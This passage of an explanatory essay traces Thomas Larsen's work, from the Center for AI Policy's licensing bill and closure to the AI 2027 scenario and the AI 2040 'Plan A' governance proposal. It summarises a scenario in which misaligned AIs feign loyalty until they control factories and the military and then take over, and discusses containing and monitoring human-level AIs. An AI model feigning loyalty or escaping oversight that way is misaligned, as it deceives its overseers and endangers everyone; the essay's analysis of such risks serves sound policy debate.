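The proposal included the tiers that Larsen had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text section by section in *RTFB* (2024). A model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would initially face no restrictions. Above that level, developers would have to register their plans, test the model every month, and stop training if it scored 80% on any of a set of benchmarks. The model would then count as high-concern, and its developers would need separate permits to use the hardware, train the model, possess its weights (its learned parameters) and deploy it. Panels of three officials would decide on applications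 within 60 days, and applicants could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Weather forecasting, self-driving cars and similar uses would qualify for a form of less than two pages.

The emergency powers would let the president suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier development for up to a year, or longer only if Congress agreed. Green-Lowe added in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, a reply to a critic, that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

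Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's aims but thought some thresholds were too low and the text left too much to the new agency. The agency would score applicants partly on reputation, which he feared would let officials favour insiders or refuse a permit to somebody they disliked. He also concluded that no high-concern model could be released for anyone to download if the agency applied its own criteria honestly. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole scheme unconstitutional. The bill had no sponsors in Congress, according to a Politico Pro passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

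The Center for AI Policy released a revised bill in April 2025. Private auditors would assess developers, and a smaller government office would check the auditors' work before issuing a deployment permit. The bill also exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). This exemption went much further than most critics had asked in 2023, when one of them proposed a limit of $10 million per model.

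### Larsen's departure and the Center's closure

Larsen was calling himself executive director by October 2023, and Green-Lowe held that title by April 2024. Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site, lists Larsen as the Center's director of strategy but marks the entry as unverifiable, so it is unclear whether he stayed on under Green-Lowe before joining the AI Futures Project.

He has given no public reason for leaving. Green-Lowe wrote that much of the volunteer team quit soon after the Center made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023. Tristan Williams, a former research fellow there, wrote in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) that disagreements about how to pursue the mission contributed to two founding members leaving early. Williams quoted an unnamed team member who had become less hopeful that Congress would pass significant legislation within a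 few years, was not excited about the team and did not feel suited to advocacy. It is unclear whether that person was Larsen.

In 2024 donors were willing to give the Center six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. The next year its funding fell by more than half. In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote in a public appeal that the Center had about $150,000 left and was spending about $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI, where Larsen had once done research, were among those that had declined to help. Green-Lowe said none of them had given him a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding. Soon afterwards Kraus announced in the Center's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the Center was closing for lack of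 money.

Green-Lowe thought the Center had done extremely important work. Its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices had accepted their edits to draft bills. None of those bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. Williams wrote that nobody really knew what effect the Center had had. He thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy, but while writing his account he came to give more weight to the Center's own mistakes, above all hiring too quickly and putting people in jobs that did not suit them. Other advocacy groups had started without the same visible trouble raising money, which supports his revised view.

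Experience in Washington had also changed how the Center presented its case. Green-Lowe reported that when his staff proposed banning or pausing superintelligence research, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, while proposing mandatory audits led to more invitations. He still wanted the government to be able to impose a pause. He thought the best opportunity had come in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI but the safety movement had no concrete policy to offer. If he was right, the opportunity Larsen had hoped to use was already passing when he launched the Center.

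### What Washington did in 2026

A year after the Center closed, the US government stopped two frontier models without any such law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that the order in practice shut the models down worldwide, because Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later.

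Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before launching it broadly. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that these steps together amount to licensing and that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered and who had access to it, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*.

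There is no evidence that the Center influenced any of this. Green-Lowe had argued that without new legislation, the government would need at least several months before it could tell companies to stop. In June 2026 it needed only one order, but this was an easier task than the one he and Larsen had in mind, because Commerce was dealing with a single company that ran its own models and complied. Halting secret training runs, or several developers at once, would still require knowing who has the chips.

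The June order also lacked most of the safeguards the Center had proposed for such a power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing because it came after deployment and followed no agreed threshold or formal test. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, people disagree about the reason for the order, with some blaming Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company and others blaming the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. Under the Center's bill, Anthropic would have known in advance that it needed a permit and could have appealed a refusal.

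The bill would still have left room for favouritism. It gave officials the wide discretion over permits that had worried Mowshowitz, and an administration could have defined safety to suit its allies, as Larks had feared. Conner fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. He still wants Congress to consider giving the government a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure and review by the courts. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the problem.

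## From AI 2027 to a plan for delaying superintelligence

By April 2025 Larsen was a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to the project's *About Us* at that time, Larsen studied the goals of AI agents and their effects on the world. He is now one of the project's two research leads. Neither his biography from that time nor his current one includes a date or reason for his move from the Center for AI Policy.

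The Center had drafted a law and lobbied for it, whereas Larsen's new colleagues wrote scenarios that gave dates for future events and hoped officials would read them.

### Why write a scenario

The group favors this method because a plan can sound reasonable in general terms and fail once somebody has to write down what happens each year. The group calls it "scenario scrutiny", the name Kevin Frazier used when he introduced it on a Lawfare podcast. A member of the team made the argument at more length in July 2026, in *Additional research for Plan A*. According to that document, most proposals for surviving an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, stay abstract so that they fit many possible futures. Nobody then has to face the trade-offs in any one future, and a contradiction can go unnoticed because nobody has worked the plan through even once.

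Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true. The AIs in the group's first scenario come to want power, and other things that help with almost any goal, for their own sake. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the group gave that outcome perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. So although a scenario can reveal that a plan is incoherent, a coherent scenario is weak evidence that events will follow it.

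Before publishing AI 2027, the authors tested their ideas in more than a dozen tabletop exercises, four-hour simulations of the arrival of AGI, with hundreds of participants. The exercises begin in the story's April 2027 because the authors thought nothing after that date was close to a robust prediction.

Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read AI 2027, including US Vice President Vance. That does not show that the scenario changed any policy, and one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that politicians cared about such documents at all.

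### *AI 2027* and Larsen's part in it

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Romeo Dean, who forecasts the supply of AI chips, wrote the content of *AI 2027*. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more readable. No passage is known to be Larsen's alone.

In the story, an American company builds an AI in early 2027 that can replace human programmers. The company uses it to speed up AI research and by the end of the year reaches superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. China steals a copy of the programmer AI and races to keep up. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, and misaligned AIs pretend to be loyal until they run the factories and the military, then take over. In the other, the leading company uses its three-month lead to make its AI safe. Humanity survives, but a committee of the president, a few appointees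 and the company's chief executive controls the superintelligence.

In a podcast discussion of the scenario, Larsen and Kokotajlo both saw a "pretty good chance" of superintelligence before 2030, according to TubeGraph's machine-generated summary, *Overview of AI Futures’ AI2027 Report and Its Policy Implications*. Kokotajlo did not expect the public to wake up in time. Larsen thought they might if extremely capable AI spread through society early, and he was willing to accept some risk from quick deployment to make that happen. He also said that everyone except the few people at the top had an interest in making control of AI more democratic. But according to the notes to The Intelligence Horizon's *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027): We have to start preparing for AGI*, he was pessimistic about whether people would deal with misaligned and misused AI in time.

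### How the forecasts moved

In 2022, Larsen's median forecast was AGI in about ten years, around 2032, while Lifland's was 25 to 30 years. By January 2026, Lifland's median was 2035, so he had moved most of the way to Larsen's original forecast.

| Date of forecast | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Larsen | AGI in about 10 years (median) |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Superintelligence in late 2027 |
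| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI in 2033 (median) |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI in 2035 (median) |
| July 2026 | *AI 2040: Plan A* | Superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not intervene |

These figures include different kinds of estimate. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. *AI 2027* followed something closer to a mode, the single most likely year. Because AGI might take decades, the median falls later than the mode. AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the press had compared its old most likely year with its new medians, which made its views seem to have changed more than they had.

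The group revised its forecasts, partly because of outside criticism. In 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal argued that the model behind the dates depended heavily on guesses. The group conceded that a graph it had posted on Twitter did not show the model's typical output, and it dropped one of its arguments for expecting progress to keep accelerating. It defended its guess at the highest score AI could reach on a test of research engineering, arguing that fitting a curve with an estimated maximum was better than fitting no curve at all. Corrections to the model were one reason for Lifland's July 2025 figure.

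The criticism weakened the model more than the scenario, since events have run only somewhat behind what the scenario predicted. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed 70 to 90% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the superintelligence predicted for late 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. In July 2026 a member of the team told a reader that their own median was 2028 or 2029, but did not say for which milestone.

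### What Plan A proposes

A reader complained in a question-and-answer session on the blog Astral Codex Ten that people who took *AI 2027* seriously felt only despair, and asked what it would take for the team to call for a pause. A team member replied that one of its next projects would be a "playbook" for governments and companies. *AI 2040: Plan A* appeared on 9 July 2026. Tremlett's *AI 2040* (2026) lists six authors for the plan, with Larsen first. He was the lead author, but according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), Kokotajlo came up with many of the core ideas and wrote much of the main text.

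AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained the plan's central assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026): the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit.

In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 lays out a scenario set in the late 2020s. A series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it cannot control AI while racing China, so it proposes a deal. China accepts because it has similar fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Both countries declare their computing power, and the world temporarily stops training new models.

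Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The plan relies on tracking chips, as the Center's registry did. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new one. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The team expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to data centres that both countries can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop.

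The team also modelled what China could do with the chips it hid. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide. The team calculates that a project of that size would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. Under the deal, the two governments must therefore finish making AI safe before a hidden rival can catch up.

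Training then resumes under a rule called total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the plan. Companies must publish their algorithms but may keep their model weights secret. A company that cannot keep a discovery secret gains less by racing to make it. The goal is for most progress to come from additional chips rather than new algorithms, because a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre.

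The two governments also set a ceiling on how capable any model may be, and raise it together. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek build models up to the ceiling and offer them to everyone, which keeps several companies and countries at a similar level. Governments also limit new computing power and robots. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, they auction permits for both and pay the proceeds to citizens. The economy still roughly doubles every year.

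In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, at about the level of the most gifted humans. Billions of AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. People do not have to trust these AIs, because outside connections are so slow that smuggling out a model's weights would take at least decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch what they do. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that they have an aligned AI, governments give it the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while politicians continue to make ordinary policy. No one builds superintelligence until after this handover.

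One reader doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after living with millions of human-level AIs for ten years. The AI Futures Project replied that if such AIs proved too capable to contain, AI capabilities should be capped at whatever lower level was safe.

### If the deal collapses

Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow enormously while banning companies from using them for the most dangerous research. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that if the deal broke down, those chips would make the race to superintelligence much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried the plan. Larsen raised a version of this problem in 2023, when he warned that a temporary pause on the largest training runs would end in a jump.

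How much the problem matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if a chip shortage would have stopped the explosion and the risk was only 10%, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them if the deal fails. American data centres might go to Mongolia, for example, within easy reach of China. When a reader pointed out that Mongolia has little electricity, the team replied that the world would be building new power stations for AI anyway and could build them there. The threat is credible only while nobody can move the chips first. Another reader suggested that a hidden, smarter AI could help its owners get a few percent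 of the chips out of range, which might be enough in an economy already full of robots.

### Publishing the algorithms

The sharpest dispute in the LessWrong comments on the scenario was about total research transparency. One commenter expected that if researchers could publish freely, they would eventually discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspecting data centres useless. The commenter wanted governments to treat the knowledge as they have treated radar and nuclear weapons, restricting it to people with security clearances and prosecuting anyone who spread it. American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories.

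A member of the team replied that banning researchers from discussing their ideas would carry the usual harms of restricting speech and make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety claims. They were open to a stricter regime if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant objected that the commenter's alternative would let officials from both countries see every secret algorithm, so either government could secretly run the dangerous one and neither could be sure that the other had not.

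That reply shows a weakness in secrecy, but it doesn't solve Plan A's problem if the efficient algorithm exists. Alexander accepts that agreements between distrustful countries become impossible once an ordinary university's computers can train a dangerous AI. He expects that to take a few decades, and the plan aims to finish sooner. Whether the disclosure rule is reasonable or reckless therefore depends on whether dangerous AI continues to need vast numbers of chips. One reader proposed that the plan's main warning sign should be small machines beginning to match recent frontier models, at which point governments would reconsider. They would have to do so early because nobody can take back a published algorithm.

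### Fewer chips, or a longer stop

Several critics would rather limit computing power than research on algorithms. A staff member of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, had worked on the scenario for months but preferred a variant called Plan A*, which lets algorithm research continue and severely restricts the supply of computing power. They thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that this version would be easier to enforce and would reduce Davidson's problem.

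Another commenter wanted to go further and destroy a large share of existing chips, the factories, and the machines that make the most advanced chips, so that the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild if the deal failed. To show why regulating algorithms would be harder than closing a physical factory, the commenter imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a harmless-looking improvement. American officials slowly notice that the company's model has become more intelligent, but by the time they get an answer from India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The commenter guessed that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by at most half.

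A member of the team thought this proposal was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry was that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would give a much greater military advantage in a world with few computers. The critic answered that such chips wear out in about five years, and that a secret AI would have no robots or factories to take over and would have to build them in plain view. The critic's argument seems stronger, at least on hidden projects. However, Plan A would allow researchers to use highly capable AIs to study alignment, which they couldn't do in a world without chips.

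The scenario also describes Plan S, a complete shutdown that could last for decades. The authors object mainly that it would probably collapse before anyone had used the time to make AI safe. Alexander points out that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A supporter of a long stop replied that the world might become more peaceful in a hundred years, as Europe has since 1926, and could then restart AI more safely.

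Others wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, perhaps through genetics. A member of the team doubted this would help much, because raising the whole world's intelligence substantially would take at least 30 or 40 years, and the people racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI were already very clever. Still, the team told one critic that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

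### Would governments agree?

All these versions assume that Washington and Beijing want a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to China are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. One possible reply is that American leaders might give up a lead they no longer consider safe, but this depends on how frightened they are, which inspections cannot change.

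The authors give a hidden Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning and conclude that it would not be worth attempting. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that slowing the United States might be valuable to China in itself. China could sign the deal, run a secret project and benefit even if the project failed.

According to TubeGraph, when Larsen and Kokotajlo discussed *AI 2027* on the podcast, the group considered a treaty to halt superintelligence far outside the political mainstream, but perhaps necessary once an intelligence explosion was under way.

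The team hopes to begin well before things become desperate. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team favours pitching the plan to the Trump administration as well as any later one. They expect political will to grow as AI disrupts more of life, but a deal made after AI has automated programming would leave hidden projects much closer to superintelligence.

Another reader of the announcement asked why a frightened government would leave AI companies in private hands. The reader noted that the United States once banned alcohol and already has legal powers it could use to take over the companies. In an election dominated by AI, the candidate with the simplest and harshest proposal might win. The agreement could survive nationalisation, since inspectors could count a government's chips as easily as a company's. But nationalisation would remove the competing companies that Plan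 A relies on to spread power, and bring the United States closer to the small committee in *AI 2027*'s less deadly ending.

### From secrecy to disclosure

The commenter who feared open research was making much the same argument Larsen had made in 2022, when he wanted OpenAI to stop publishing its capabilities research. In a 2023 comment, Larsen also called it dangerous to release frontier models for anyone to download. Plan A still restricts such releases but requires companies to publish the research behind the models.

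The two positions are compatible if the circumstances differ. In 2022 no government limited how many chips a laboratory could use, so a published improvement helped every competitor go faster. Under Plan A, a company that learns of an improvement still may not exceed the ceiling, and it has less reason to invest in discoveries that it knows will become public. Publishing without the ceiling would bring back the problem Larsen described in 2022. In its replies to readers, the team defends the rule on these grounds and does not mention his earlier view. It is also unclear how much of the rule was Larsen's, since Plan A has six authors and many of the ideas came from Kokotajlo.

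His position on concentrating AI development changed in a similar way. In 2022 he wanted the major AI projects to merge, but did not discuss who would control the result. *AI 2027* made that question hard to avoid, because even its better ending leaves a handful of people in command of a superintelligence. On the podcast about the scenario, he and Kokotajlo considered both several companies that governments keep level with each other and a single large project under democratic control. Plan A involves several companies in at least two countries and relies on the shared ceiling to restrain the competition Larsen had once hoped a merger would end.
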